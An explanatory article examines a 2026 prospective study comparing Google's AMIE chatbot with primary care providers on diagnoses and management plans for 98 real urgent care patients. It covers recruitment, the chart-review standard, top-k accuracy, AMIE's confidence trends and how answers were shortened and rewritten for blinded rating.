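# How AMIE's diagnoses and management plans compared with physicians' in the 2026 study of real urgent care patients

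## What was compared, and in which patients

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research chatbot from Google that interviews patients by text, lists the conditions that might explain their symptoms and proposes what to do next. Between April and November 2025, researchers from Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, an academic hospital in Boston, tested it with real patients of the hospital's primary care practice. These patients had booked urgent care visits, which here means appointments for new problems that are not emergencies. One hundred of them completed a chat with AMIE before the visit, and 98 then saw a clinician as planned.

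For each of those 98 patients, the researchers had diagnoses and a management plan from AMIE and from the primary care provider (PCP) who treated the patient. Physicians rated both sets without being told which was which. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two were similar in overall quality, but that the raters scored the PCPs' plans higher for practicality and cost-effectiveness.

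Google's earlier tests of AMIE as an interviewer used actors. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), actors played patients in 159 scripted cases and consulted either AMIE or a primary care physician. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialist physicians rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. But the physicians had to use text chat, which is not how they normally see patients. The scripted cases were also tidier than real ones, in which patients may be anxious, vague or bad at typing, and nobody has written down the right answer in advance. Brodeur and colleagues wanted a fairer comparison, with each side using its usual medium: AMIE by text, and the primary care physician in person or by telehealth.

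### Differential diagnosis and management plan

This invented case illustrates what the raters were looking at. A 46-year-old woman has had a dry cough for three weeks. She has no fever, had a cold last month, and recently started taking a new tablet for high blood pressure.

Her differential diagnosis is the ranked list of conditions that could explain the cough. It might start with a cough lingering after the cold, followed by a side effect of the tablet (some blood pressure drugs cause a dry cough), asthma and acid reflux. Her management plan is the set of next steps. A clinician might listen to her chest and order an X-ray only if something sounds wrong, switch her to a different tablet, and ask her to come back in four weeks if the cough persists, or at once if she becomes short of breath. Brodeur and colleagues divided every plan in the same way, into diagnostic, treatment and follow-up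 steps.

The raters scored lists and plans separately, so the scores can show when a good list is followed by a poor plan. Someone could name all four possibilities correctly and then order a CT scan, a set of blood tests and a specialist referral to investigate them all at once. That plan would deserve a low score, at least on cost, even though the list deserved a high one.

### How AMIE conducted the interview

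The version of AMIE in this study ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's general-purpose language model, with no extra medical training. Its medical behavior came from instructions and from the way the developers structured the conversation. They started from an earlier Google design and adjusted it using feedback from clinicians and practice conversations with simulated patients. The AMIE that Tu and colleagues tested on actors, however, was trained using simulated medical dialogues. Because the two systems were built quite differently, the actor study's findings that AMIE outperformed doctors do not automatically apply to this version.

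While it chats, AMIE keeps working notes that the patient does not see: a summary of the case so far, a provisional differential diagnosis, a list of missing information and a draft management plan. It uses these notes to choose its next question. If the woman with the cough mentions a new tablet, AMIE can move a drug side effect up the provisional list and ask which tablet it is.

The conversation moves through five phases, each with its own instructions:

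1. Intake. AMIE opens the conversation and collects basic details and the main complaint.
2. History taking. It asks about symptoms and relevant medical history, choosing questions to suit its current hypotheses instead of following a fixed questionnaire.
3. Diagnostic validation. It asks further questions to separate the remaining candidates, then summarizes the case back to the patient and invites corrections.
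4. Delivering the assessment. It presents possible diagnoses and options, with disclaimers, as things to discuss with the PCP.
5. Wrap-up. It checks that the patient has understood and takes further questions until the patient chooses to stop. In some cases it revises its assessment here.

After the chat, AMIE writes a summary of it. In this study it also generated a management plan, which the researchers stored for the later comparison.

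After 50 encounters, the team switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a faster model in the same family, because a lack of computing power in the research infrastructure had made AMIE slow to respond. Brodeur and colleagues describe the effect on quality as "minimal expected degradation", which is an expectation rather than a measurement. Their headline ratings pool all 98 cases, roughly half from each model, so a modest difference between the models might not show in the average.

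### From the chat to the chart review

A research coordinator screened the practice's bookings every day and sent eligible patients an invitation through its online portal, followed by a phone call. Patients received $25 for the chat. Recruitment was slower than the team had hoped, and midway through they raised the payment to $50.

If the woman with the cough had taken part, she would first have signed a consent form and filled in a short survey. Then, in the five days before her appointment, she would have opened the chat on her own computer while sharing her screen over a video call. An AI supervisor, one of seven internists (specialists in internal medicine) who shared the job, watched each chat live with their camera off. The supervisor was told to stop the chat if there was immediate danger to anyone, serious distress, potential clinical harm or a request from the patient to end the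 session. No chat met any of these criteria. Afterwards, the supervisor talked with the patient and corrected any mistakes AMIE had made.

Before the visit, research staff sent the PCP, who was always someone other than the supervisor, the chat transcript and AMIE's summary. The PCP then saw the patient as usual, in person or by telehealth, made a diagnosis and decided what to do.

Eight weeks after the visit, a chart-review panel of three internists reviewed the patient's chart, which by then could contain laboratory results, scans and specialists' notes that weren't available on the day. The panel settled on the most reasonable final diagnosis and extracted the PCP's own differential diagnosis and management plan from the record. Eight physicians, the clinical evaluators, did the rating, with three assigned to each case.

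Patients saw AMIE's list of possible diagnoses at the end of the chat, and PCPs saw the same list in the transcript, so it could have influenced the patient's care. AMIE also logged a management plan for the researchers. Neither patients nor PCPs saw that plan, so it could not have affected care.

PCPs may have seen some of the ideas in AMIE's stored plan, even though the plan itself was hidden from them. They received the transcript of AMIE's chat with the patient, and AMIE could offer some suggestions in that chat if the patient asked about next steps. When a resident (a doctor still in specialist training) handled the visit, the transcript went to the resident and not to the senior doctor overseeing the case.

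### How 1,452 visits became 98 cases

The practice, Healthcare Associates, has about 40,000 patients and scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study period. Of the eligible patients whom the researchers reached by phone, 140 agreed to take part. Twenty of these never completed the online consent form, and six completed it but missed their session with AMIE. The other 114 started a chat.

Fourteen of the 114 patients dropped out. Seven had technical problems or departed from the study protocol, and system failures ended the session for five more. The other two turned out to have complaints that the study excluded, one related to pregnancy and one to mental health. In both cases, the reason for the visit in the chart did not match what the patient wanted to discuss.

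One hundred patients finished the chat, but two never had their visit. One was outside Massachusetts on the day of a telehealth appointment, which state law does not allow, and the other's symptoms had cleared up. Both later followed up with their PCP and came to no harm. The analysis covers the remaining 98 patients, about 7% of the urgent care visits scheduled in those months.

The entry criteria explain part of that drop. Patients had to be:

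- adults already registered with the practice and enrolled in its online portal
- booked for a single main complaint that triage staff had judged not to be an emergency
- recorded as having English as their primary language
- able to use a laptop or desktop computer, since the supervision depended on screen sharing and ruled out phones

The hospital's ethics board required the researchers to leave out patients with a known pregnancy. The researchers also chose to leave out mental health complaints, because nobody had validated AMIE for psychiatric problems, even in simulation.

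These rules, and who chose to volunteer, produced a younger group than the practice usually sees. About half of the 98 patients (51%) were under 50, while more than half of all urgent care visits in the period involved people over 60. Brodeur and colleagues suggest the computer requirement as a likely cause. The sample was closer to the clinic's norm in sex (68% women, against 74%) and race (49% White, against 52%). Chatbot use varied, with 37% using one several times a week and 38% less than once a month or never.

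Because the sample was younger, the ratings are less informative about the older patients who account for most of this clinic's urgent care visits. Older patients tend to have longer medication lists and more complicated histories, and the supervisors said in interviews that chats with them often ran long for that reason. The younger sample gives neither AMIE nor the PCPs an obvious advantage, since both assessed the same 98 people.

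### The mix of complaints

To check whether the cases were typical, the researchers compared the study's diagnoses with those from all new urgent care visits in the same period. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort both sets into categories from a family medicine teaching guide. These are the larger categories and the ones where the two sets differ most.

| Category | Study cases | Share of study | Share of all urgent care visits |
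|---|---|---|---|
| Upper respiratory, head, eyes, ears, nose and throat | 14 | 14.3% | 18.3% |
| Skin lesions, rashes and bites | 13 | 13.3% | 7.3% |
| Low back and neck pain | 12 | 12.2% | 5.0% |
| Joint pain and injury | 11 | 11.2% | 12.5% |
| Vaginal discharge and sexually transmitted infections | 7 | 7.1% | 4.1% |
| Abdominal pain and digestive symptoms | 6 | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Medication effects and reactions | 4 | 4.1% | 0.3% |
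| Metabolic and hormonal disorders | 0 | 0.0% | 6.4% |
| Other (rare or complex) | 8 | 8.2% | 20.5% |

Much of this is routine primary care, such as colds, rashes, and back and joint pain. Each case accounts for about one percentage point, so most of the smaller differences between the study and the clinic mean little. Back and neck pain was clearly more common in the study than in the clinic, and the study included no metabolic or hormonal disorders.

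There is an error somewhere in the published table, which makes its last row hard to interpret. The study column gives a total of 98, but its entries add up to 89, so nine cases have no category. As printed, the last row suggests that unusual cases were less than half as common in the study as they normally are at the clinic, which would be the most worrying difference. We can't tell from the table how many of the nine belonged under "other". If none did, the sample was noticeably short of hard cases, but if all did, that share would rise to about 17% and the gap would nearly close.

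The table also lists one study case under depression and anxiety and another under pregnancy and vaginal bleeding, though neither necessarily broke the exclusion rules. Those rules covered known pregnancy and the complaint that brought the patient in, while the table groups cases by diagnosis. A patient with a permitted complaint can be diagnosed with anxiety, and vaginal bleeding can occur without pregnancy.

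### The clinicians on the other side

"PCP" covers people with different amounts of training. Eleven attending physicians (fully trained doctors with final responsibility for their patients), 61 residents and 5 nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training that lets them diagnose and treat) agreed to take part, but not all of them had a study patient. Of the 100 patients who completed a chat, 62 had appointments with attending physicians, 26 with residents and 12 with nurse practitioners.

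Describing the study as AMIE against physicians is slightly imprecise, since nurse practitioners handled roughly one visit in eight. Nurse practitioners at this practice work without direct oversight from an attending physician, but an attending had to oversee the final plan for each resident's visit, so the plans that raters scored as residents' were partly the attending's work.

The PCP was also not necessarily the patient's regular one, because patients whose regular PCP had no free slot saw another who did. Some PCPs would have known their patient for years, while others would have been meeting the patient for the first time, though they too could open the medical record.

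### A secondary question in a feasibility study

The study was mainly meant to test whether a chatbot like AMIE could work safely in a real clinic, not whether it diagnoses as well as a PCP. Brodeur and colleagues registered it for that purpose in advance on ClinicalTrials.gov (NCT06911398). The primary outcomes were the number of chats that supervisors had to stop, the quality of AMIE's conversation, and the experiences of patients and PCPs, including patients' attitudes toward AI, which became more positive after the chat. Clinical reasoning, meaning the quality of the diagnoses and plans, was a secondary outcome.

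That ranking affected the size of the study. The researchers planned to stop at 200 consenting patients or 100 completed chats, whichever came first. They chose this size because the practice could realistically recruit that many patients and because it was similar to the size of the earlier tests with actors. A trial whose main aim was to compare AMIE with PCPs would normally base its size on the number of patients needed to detect the smallest difference that matters.

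The study also had a single arm, meaning that every patient used AMIE and no comparison group saw their PCP without it. It compared AMIE's and the PCPs' answers about the same patients, but it could not test whether patients fare better, or visits go better, when AMIE interviews them first. In Google's own account, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge that without controlled comparisons the study cannot support quantitative claims about AMIE's benefit over the usual way of working.

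The clinical reasoning results come from two separate exercises. In the first, physicians checked AMIE's list of diagnoses against the final diagnosis in the chart. The widely quoted 90% is the share of cases in which the list contained the right diagnosis. The physicians did not calculate an equivalent figure for the PCPs, so the 90% can't be compared with the PCPs' performance. In the second exercise, the clinical evaluators rated both AMIE's answers and the PCPs' answers. Any claim that AMIE and the PCPs performed similarly is based on those ratings.

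### From preprint to *The Lancet*

Brodeur and colleagues posted their results as a preprint, before peer review, on March 9, 2026. Google published the summary by Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam on March 11. The peer-reviewed version appeared in *The Lancet* in October, and Google announced it on October 8 in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, a post by Schaekermann (2026), one of the study's senior authors. The post's title emphasizes relationships rather than diagnosis, which fits the order of the study's outcomes.

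Press accounts of the *Lancet* version match the preprint on the main diagnostic and management findings. *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits* (Yesil, 2026) reports the same 98 patients, the same 90% figure and the same advantages for the PCPs in cost-effectiveness and practicality. The March preprint already reported both advantages and claimed no more than similar quality overall, so Yesil's statement that peer review "softened the narrative" after early claims of broad superiority doesn't describe it well.

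The sources do differ on one number, the count of supervisors' interventions. In the preprint, supervisors addressed patients three times: once to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE, which had placed a past operation in the future. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to "as many as six" chats. Yesil calls such additions frequent, which seems an overstatement for six chats in about a hundred. Neither count affects the evaluators' ratings of the diagnoses and plans. The diagnostic and management figures in this and the following sections come from the preprint.

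## Settling the final diagnosis and checking AMIE's list against it

Brodeur and colleagues had the chart-review panel decide the right diagnosis in each case, and two of its members then checked whether AMIE had listed it. The claim that AMIE's list contained the right diagnosis in 90% of cases therefore depends on the panel's judgment.

### What the chart-review panel did

The panel's three internists could use everything added to a patient's record in the eight weeks after the visit. Diagnoses that seem equally likely at the visit can become easier to tell apart over time.

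In the invented case of the woman with a cough, either a lingering cold or a side effect of her new blood pressure tablet could explain the cough at the time of her visit. If her clinician switched her to a different tablet, and a note from five weeks later recorded that the cough stopped soon after the switch, the panel would have good reason to settle on the tablet as the cause. It wouldn't have proof, since a cough after a cold can clear up in the same few weeks.

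The panel did not see AMIE's output while it was deciding on the final diagnosis. Many complaints have more than one reasonable diagnosis, and a reviewer who had just read AMIE's list might lean toward its top entry in a close call, which would inflate AMIE's measured accuracy.

AMIE's list could still reach the panel through the PCP, who received it with the chat transcript. PCPs returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and for 44 of those they had been able to look at the transcript or its summary first. A PCP who had read "side effect of the tablet" may have been more likely to write that in the chart, which the panel then read.

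The blinding also had a smaller gap. One of the three panel members checked that staff had removed names and other identifying details from the chat transcripts before the transcripts went to Google. The paper doesn't specify whether this check came before or after the panel settled the diagnoses. If it came first for some patients, that panel member had already read AMIE's lists for them, though without names attached. This seems unlikely to have changed many diagnoses.

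### The Bond/Graber scale

Two of the three panel members then scored AMIE's lists. For each case, they had the list, the chat transcript and the final diagnosis. They scored every case separately, then discussed any they had scored differently until they agreed.

They used the Bond/Graber scale, named after the first and last authors listed on a review of diagnosis software. In that review, *Differential Diagnosis Generators*, Bond, Schwartz and colleagues (2012) found 23 programs that might turn a patient's findings into a list of possible diagnoses, and kept the four that met their criteria. They ran 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a self-assessment program for physicians through each one, and scored every result from one to five, where five meant that the exact diagnosis was on the list. The two best programs, Isabel and DXplain, both averaged 3.45, and the weakest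 averaged 1.70.

Google's researchers had already applied the scale to an earlier version of AMIE in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), which defines all five points. The table paraphrases those definitions and adds the scores that AMIE's lists received in the urgent care study.

| Score | What the list contains | AMIE's lists (of 98) |
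|---|---|---|
| 5 | The correct diagnosis | 80 |
| 4 | Something very close to it, but not an exact match | 8 |
| 3 | Something closely related that might have helped in finding it | 8 |
| 2 | Something related, but unlikely to have helped | 1 |
| 1 | Nothing related to it | 1 |

The average works out at about 4.7, far above the 3.45 of the best programs in 2012. But those programs were tested on published test cases and AMIE on everyday urgent care complaints, so comparing the two averages doesn't measure progress in the software.

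Brodeur and colleagues counted a list that scored 4 or 5 as a match and one that scored 3 or lower as a miss. For each match, the two raters also recorded where the diagnosis ranked on AMIE's list.

### One list, scored

Suppose AMIE had given the woman with the cough this list:

1. Cough lingering after a cold
2. Side effect of the blood pressure tablet
3. Asthma
4. Acid reflux

If the panel's final diagnosis is a cough caused by the tablet, the list scores 5 because it includes that exact diagnosis. The diagnosis is second on the list, so the case counts as correct for top-2 accuracy and every longer cutoff, but not for top-1.

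Suppose a specialist instead diagnoses cough-variant asthma, a form of asthma in which a cough is the only symptom. The list has only the broader term "asthma". One rater might give that a 4 (very close) and another a 5 (correct). Their disagreement wouldn't affect the accuracy figures, because both scores count as a match at rank 3.

The choice of score could matter more if the final diagnosis were instead eosinophilic bronchitis, in which the airways are inflamed much as they are in asthma but the usual breathing tests come back normal. "Asthma" is closely related and might have led a clinician toward the right diagnosis, which fits the description of a 3. A generous rater could call it very close and give it a 4, which would change the case from a miss to a match.

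### How often AMIE listed the final diagnosis

The table shows the number of cases in which the final diagnosis appeared among the first *k* entries of AMIE's list.

| First *k* entries | Cases with a match | Share of 98 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 56.1% | 46% to 66% |
| 2 | 68 | 69.4% | 60% to 79% |
| 3 | 73 | 74.5% | 66% to 83% |
| 4 | 78 | 79.6% | 72% to 88% |
| 5 | 83 | 84.7% | 78% to 92% |
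| 6 | 85 | 86.7% | 80% to 93% |
| 7 to 10 | 88 | 89.8% | 84% to 96% |

The paper shows the intervals as bars on a chart. The figures here are calculated from the counts using the standard formula for a proportion, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of matches and *n* is the number of cases. For 88 matches in 98 cases, *p* is 0.898 and the margin is about 0.06, or six percentage points either way. The intervals account for chance in which 98 patients took part, but not for mistakes in the final diagnoses or the scoring.

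The familiar 90%, in the last row, is the share of cases in which the diagnosis was anywhere on AMIE's list. Google's announcement describes it as a match within the top seven. The count stops rising at seven, which doesn't seem to have been a limit chosen in advance. In 15 of the 88 matches, the diagnosis was in fourth to seventh place.

The relevant row depends on who is reading the list. The 90% figure applies to a PCP who uses the list as a reminder of what to consider, since a PCP can work through seven entries. A patient who took the first entry as the answer would have been wrong in 43 of the 98 cases.

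Top-*k* accuracy also has no penalty for length. An extra entry can turn a miss into a match, but it can never do the reverse, so a system that lists more conditions has more chances to be right. For a complaint with a handful of common causes, even a standard textbook list might do fairly well. (For the separate comparison with the PCPs, the researchers shortened the longer list in each case. The accuracy figures here use AMIE's lists before that step.)

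### Near misses and the judgement behind them

Of the ten misses, eight scored 3, meaning the list included something closely related that might have helped. One scored 2. The other scored 1, meaning AMIE listed nothing related to the final diagnosis.

The paper doesn't identify the conditions AMIE missed. For safety, which conditions it missed matters more than how many, but a missed muscle strain lowers the accuracy as much as a missed cancer does.

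Eight lists scored 4 and eight scored 3, so the result depends a good deal on how the raters distinguished "very close" from "closely related". If only exact diagnoses counted, accuracy would fall to 80 of 98, or 82%. If the 3s counted as well as the 4s, it would rise to 96 of 98, or 98%. Neither rule would be better than the one the researchers used, which is a common way to apply the scale.

McDuff and colleagues had the same difficulty, noting that people can disagree about whether an entry is specific enough to count as correct. They thought this was probably why their results differed from those of another team that had used some of the same cases. Using two raters, as the urgent care study did, reduces the problem somewhat. But the urgent care paper doesn't report how often the two raters disagreed before they talked, which would have shown how hard the judgments were.

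The raters also knew they were scoring AMIE's work, since they scored only AMIE's lists on this scale. Both were authors of the study, and the paper discloses that one, Adam Rodman, was a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study period. Scores from outside raters who marked a mixture of AMIE's and clinicians' lists would have been more convincing, though none of this means that the two raters were lenient.

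### When the final diagnosis was only the PCP's opinion

Many urgent care complaints go away by themselves. The patient doesn't come back, and eight weeks later the chart contains little more than it did on the day of the visit. In such cases the panel had to rely on the PCP's presumptive diagnosis, meaning the PCP's best judgement without further testing.

After the study, one internist went through the charts and labeled each case by how the final diagnosis had come about:

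- In 35 cases it was the PCP's presumptive diagnosis, with no specialist or test involved.
- In 31 cases a specialist was involved.
- In 46 cases a diagnostic test confirmed it, such as a scan, a laboratory test or a biopsy.

These groups add up to 112 because the last two overlap. Fourteen patients had both a specialist and a confirming test, 17 had only a specialist, and 32 had only a test.

A presumptive diagnosis is a weak standard because it hasn't been confirmed. If the woman's cough fades after her visit, her chart fits a lingering cold, mild reflux and several other explanations equally well, and whatever her PCP wrote down becomes the final diagnosis. The raters would then mark AMIE wrong if it had correctly listed something else, and they would give it credit for making the same mistake as the PCP. In these 35 cases, AMIE's accuracy score measures how often it agreed with the PCP,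 who in many cases had been able to read its list.

The 46 cases with a confirming test are therefore the best evidence that AMIE's lists were good. Brodeur and colleagues report that accuracy remained high in this group. Both they and Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam say it tended to be higher in the 52 cases without a test, where the final diagnosis was only the PCP's presumptive one. The paper plots each subgroup's accuracy without giving percentages, and it reports no statistically significant differences.

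That doesn't rule out a real gap, because the groups are small. If, for example, seven of the ten misses were among the 46 tested cases and three were among the other 52, accuracy would be 85% in the first group and 94% in the second. A difference that large could still easily arise by chance.

If the gap is real, it has at least two plausible explanations. Patients who need no tests may have simpler problems, such as colds and strained backs, which are easier to identify from a conversation. Or the marking may have been less strict, because matching the diagnosis of a PCP who has heard much the same story (and perhaps read AMIE's list) is easier than matching a biopsy result. The study's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

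Tests are not a perfect standard either. They only detect what someone decides to test for, and the PCP usually makes that decision. A slow-moving disease might also take longer than eight weeks to become apparent. But a positive laboratory result doesn't depend on whether the PCP and AMIE agreed.

### Why there is no matching figure for the PCPs

Neither the preprint nor the account by Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam gives a top-*k* accuracy for the PCPs. Press coverage of the *Lancet* version repeats the 90% for AMIE, also without a comparable figure for the PCPs.

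The panel extracted the PCPs' lists of diagnoses from the charts, and the survey after each visit also asked the PCP for a numbered list of any length. But scoring the PCPs on these lists would be circular in the 35 presumptive cases, because the PCP's own opinion was the final diagnosis.

To see how much this could distort a comparison, suppose the PCPs had put the right diagnosis first in 35 of the 63 cases that involved a specialist or a test. That is 56%, the same as AMIE's rate across all cases. They would automatically be right in the 35 presumptive cases too, which would bring them to 70 of 98, or 71%. They would appear 15 points better than AMIE without having diagnosed anyone more accurately.

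Scoring both sides only in the 46 cases where a test confirmed the diagnosis would avoid this problem, but it would leave a small sample. Clinicians' lists extracted from charts may also be incomplete, because clinicians don't usually write down every condition they consider. The survey asked PCPs for their lists directly, but they completed it for only 60 of the 98 visits.

In an earlier experiment, McDuff and colleagues compared AMIE's diagnostic lists with physicians' on 302 difficult cases published by the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The hospital that treated the patients had established the diagnoses. Two internists from a group of twenty read each case and first made their lists without help. Specialists who had the full case report then scored the internists' lists and AMIE's on the same five-point scale. AMIE included the diagnosis among its first ten entries in 59.1% of cases,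 compared with 33.6% for the unassisted internists. It ranked the diagnosis first in 29.2% of cases, compared with 15.9% for the internists.

AMIE's 59% looks strong compared with the internists' 34%, though it is well below the 90% in urgent care. The internists typically gave six diagnoses and AMIE gave ten, so McDuff and colleagues also checked whether AMIE had gained from its longer lists. When they cut AMIE's list in each case to the length of the internist's, its accuracy was still about 59%.

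Those results can't supply what is missing from the urgent care study. The earlier AMIE was a different model with extra medical training, and the cases were chosen because they were hard to diagnose. The internists also worked from a written report, so they couldn't question or examine the patient the way a PCP can when someone comes in with a sore back.

Researchers can also score clinicians and AI against a later diagnosis in real patients. *Clinical Decision-Making of Artificial Intelligence vs Medical Professionals in Patients With Syncope* compared how often physicians, other health professionals and OpenAI's GPT-4o included the final diagnosis in their initial lists for people who had fainted. It also calculated a precision score, with a point for including the diagnosis and a penalty for listing too many others. A similar penalty would have been useful in the AMIE study, where entries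 in fourth to seventh place could only raise the score.

### AMIE's working list, turn by turn

The results so far concern the list at the end of the chat. Because AMIE keeps a provisional list in its hidden notes, the researchers could also look at how its diagnosis developed during the conversation.

The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract AMIE's provisional list of diagnoses, and the probability given to each, from every turn of the chat. They then gave Gemini the final diagnosis and had it mark which entries were correct and score the whole list on the Bond/Graber scale. Scoring by hand would have meant assessing a new list for each turn of 98 conversations.

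An automated rater is a reasonable shortcut, but its weakness here is that AMIE itself ran on Gemini models. A model may too readily score another model's loose wording as a match, particularly when the two are closely related. McDuff and colleagues compared automated and human scoring in their own experiment and found broadly similar results, which is somewhat reassuring, though they used older models and harder cases. The urgent care paper reports no such check, even though the physicians' scores for the final lists would have made one possible.

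To see what distinguished good conversations from bad ones, the researchers used the physicians' scores to split them into two groups. They counted 55 conversations as successful because AMIE's first entry matched the final diagnosis. They counted the other 43 as unsuccessful, even though the right diagnosis was further down AMIE's list in 33 of them and AMIE missed it in only ten.

In the successful conversations, AMIE's provisional list was often accurate from the first turn and became more accurate as the patient answered more questions. In the unsuccessful ones, the list was much less accurate at the start and about the same by the end.

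AMIE's confidence followed a different pattern. The researchers measured it by the probability AMIE gave to its first entry and by the entropy of the whole list, which shows how widely the probabilities are spread. Entropy is −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each condition. If AMIE gave the four explanations for the woman's cough 25% each, the entropy would be 2 bits, the highest possible for four options. If it gave one of them 85% and the others 5% each, the entropy would fall to about 0.85 bits.

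As the conversations went on, the probability of the first entry tended to rise and the entropy tended to fall. This happened even in the unsuccessful conversations, where AMIE's lists did not improve. The researchers found no significant difference in uncertainty between successful and unsuccessful conversations.

Brodeur and colleagues compare this to premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis too early and no longer seriously considering alternatives. They note that physicians' confidence is also a poor guide to their accuracy. The comparison may be apt, but the data also fit a simpler explanation. Some conditions are hard to identify without examining the patient or running a test, so more questions wouldn't have helped much even if AMIE had kept considering alternatives. Part of the contrast also comes from how the researchers formed the groups. They sorted the conversations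 by how they ended, so easy cases would tend to land in the successful group and look good from the first turn.

Whichever explanation of the confidence finding is right, a PCP couldn't have used AMIE's own probabilities to pick out the patients whose lists needed a second look. The researchers also argue that showing physicians a model's reasoning is unlikely to improve their diagnoses. Their study didn't test that, because the researchers considered AMIE's hidden notes too long to read before a visit and never gave them to the PCPs.

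## Disguising which answers came from AMIE

Brodeur and colleagues gave the clinical evaluators AMIE's and the PCPs' answers to each case in random order, labeled only as candidates A and B. Because a chatbot's plan and a doctor's chart note look quite different, the researchers also shortened the lists of diagnoses and had a language model rewrite both sides' answers in one style. This made the source harder to guess, but it also meant that the evaluators never rated exactly what AMIE or the PCPs had written.

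### Why the source had to be hidden, and what could reveal it

A physician who knows that a plan came from a chatbot might distrust it and score it lower than the same plan from a colleague, or be impressed that software could produce it and score it higher. Recruiting more evaluators wouldn't solve this, because if most of them lean the same way, their combined rating will too.

The researchers worried most that length would reveal which answers were AMIE's, since it tended to list more diagnoses than the PCPs did. Their rewriting instructions, which the paper prints in full, point to other clues. The instructions ban the past tense, which PCPs naturally use in chart notes to record what has already happened. They also ban any mention of the upcoming appointment. AMIE produced its plan before the visit and might suggest raising something with the PCP. A PCP already seeing the patient would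 have no reason to write that.

Level of detail is another clue. Doctors often write notes in shorthand and leave out what a colleague would take for granted, while chatbots usually write full sentences and give reasons.

### How the researchers prepared the answers

The preparation had four steps:

1. Extraction. The chart-review panel took each PCP's differential diagnosis and management plan from the patient's chart. AMIE's answers were already in the system's logs.
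2. Shortening. The researchers cut the longer list of diagnoses in each case to the length of the shorter one. The longer list was usually AMIE's.
3. Rewriting. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model AMIE itself ran on for the first half of the study, rewrote both sides' answers to fit a template.
4. Checking. The study team compared a sample of the rewritten answers with the originals.

Extraction takes some judgment. If a note reads "likely viral, doubt pneumonia", the panel has to decide whether pneumonia belongs on the PCP's list. If the panel leaves it out, the PCP's list has one entry instead of two, so the evaluators see only one of AMIE's entries.

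The instructions required Gemini to rewrite each management plan as exactly two diagnostic steps, two treatment steps and two follow-up steps, each a recommendation of 10 to 20 words. Every plan therefore had six steps and 60 to 120 words, whatever its original length. For lists of diagnoses, Gemini had to limit each condition to ten words, keep the original order and remove blank entries such as "None".

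Both sets of instructions required Gemini to make the answers sound as if an AI model had written them, so the PCPs' answers had to resemble AMIE's rather than the other way around. This removed any advantage AMIE might have had from writing more fluently, but it also means that the evaluators judged the PCPs' decisions in Gemini's words.

The instructions for plans contradict each other by requiring exactly two steps under each heading while forbidding Gemini to add or remove anything. To fit the two-step format, Gemini would have to merge or omit tests if a plan had five, and put something under the heading if it had none.

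### One case, before and after

Suppose the PCP who sees the woman with the cough writes this in her chart:

> Dry cough 3 wks, ACEi vs post-viral. Lungs clear. D/c lisinopril, start losartan. RTC 4 wks if no better.

The PCP thinks the patient's cough could be a side effect of her new tablet, lisinopril (an ACE inhibitor, or "ACEi"), or an after-effect of a cold. The PCP has listened to her lungs, replaced the drug and asked her to return in four weeks if the cough is no better.

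AMIE's list is the same as before, with asthma and acid reflux in third and fourth place. Suppose its plan contains eleven suggestions:

- For diagnosis, it proposes a review of her medicines, a chest X-ray, a blood count and a breathing test for asthma.
- For treatment, it proposes asking the PCP about replacing lisinopril, taking honey and fluids, and trying a reflux drug for two weeks.
- For follow-up, it tells her to keep her appointment, write a symptom diary, return in three weeks if the cough persists, and get emergency care if she has trouble breathing, has chest pain or coughs up blood.

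The PCP named two conditions, so AMIE's list loses asthma and reflux. The two lists now contain the same conditions in opposite orders. After rewriting, the plans might look like this:

| Step | PCP's plan | AMIE's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic 1 | Listen to the lungs to check for signs of infection or narrowed airways. | Review all current medicines, including lisinopril, as possible causes of the cough. |
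| Diagnostic 2 | Hold off on imaging and blood tests while the lungs sound clear. | Order a chest X-ray, a blood count and a breathing test for asthma. |
| Treatment 1 | Stop lisinopril, since this type of blood pressure drug can cause a dry cough. | Consider replacing lisinopril with a blood pressure drug less likely to cause coughing. |
| Treatment 2 | Start losartan in its place to keep the patient's blood pressure under control. | Try honey and fluids, then two weeks of a drug for acid reflux. |
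| Follow-up 1 | Check after four weeks whether the cough has improved on the new tablet. | Return in three weeks if the cough persists, bringing a diary of symptoms. |
| Follow-up 2 | Return to the clinic at that point if the cough is no better. | Seek emergency care for shortness of breath, chest pain or coughing up blood. |

The rewritten plan gives a reason for stopping lisinopril, which the PCP's note did not. It also presents the lack of tests as a deliberate choice, although the PCP simply didn't order any and the note said nothing about holding off on them. An evaluator scoring cost-effectiveness might reward that apparent choice. The template also drops the PCP's finding that the lungs were clear and replaces it with a recommendation to listen to them.

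Gemini's rewrite mostly made AMIE's plan neater, since its eleven suggestions now take up no more space than the PCP's few. A different rewrite could have changed the plan more. If Gemini had dropped the emergency warning to make room for the diary, the plan would have looked less safe than it was, and leaving out the blood count and the breathing test would have made it look cheaper than it was.

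This version keeps all three tests, so an evaluator who expects chatbots to order too many would probably guess which plan was AMIE's. Rewriting can hide the style of an answer, but hiding a difference in the medical advice would change what the evaluators are supposed to rate.

### What shortening may have cost AMIE

If a specialist later found that the woman had asthma, shortening AMIE's list would have removed the correct diagnosis. The highest score on the evaluators' scale went to a sensible list that included the correct diagnosis, so a cut like this could lower AMIE's rating.

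The top-*k* accuracy figures give an idea of how often this could have happened. If every PCP had named three conditions, AMIE's shortened lists would have included the final diagnosis in 73 cases instead of 88. With two conditions the number would have fallen to 68, and with one to 55.

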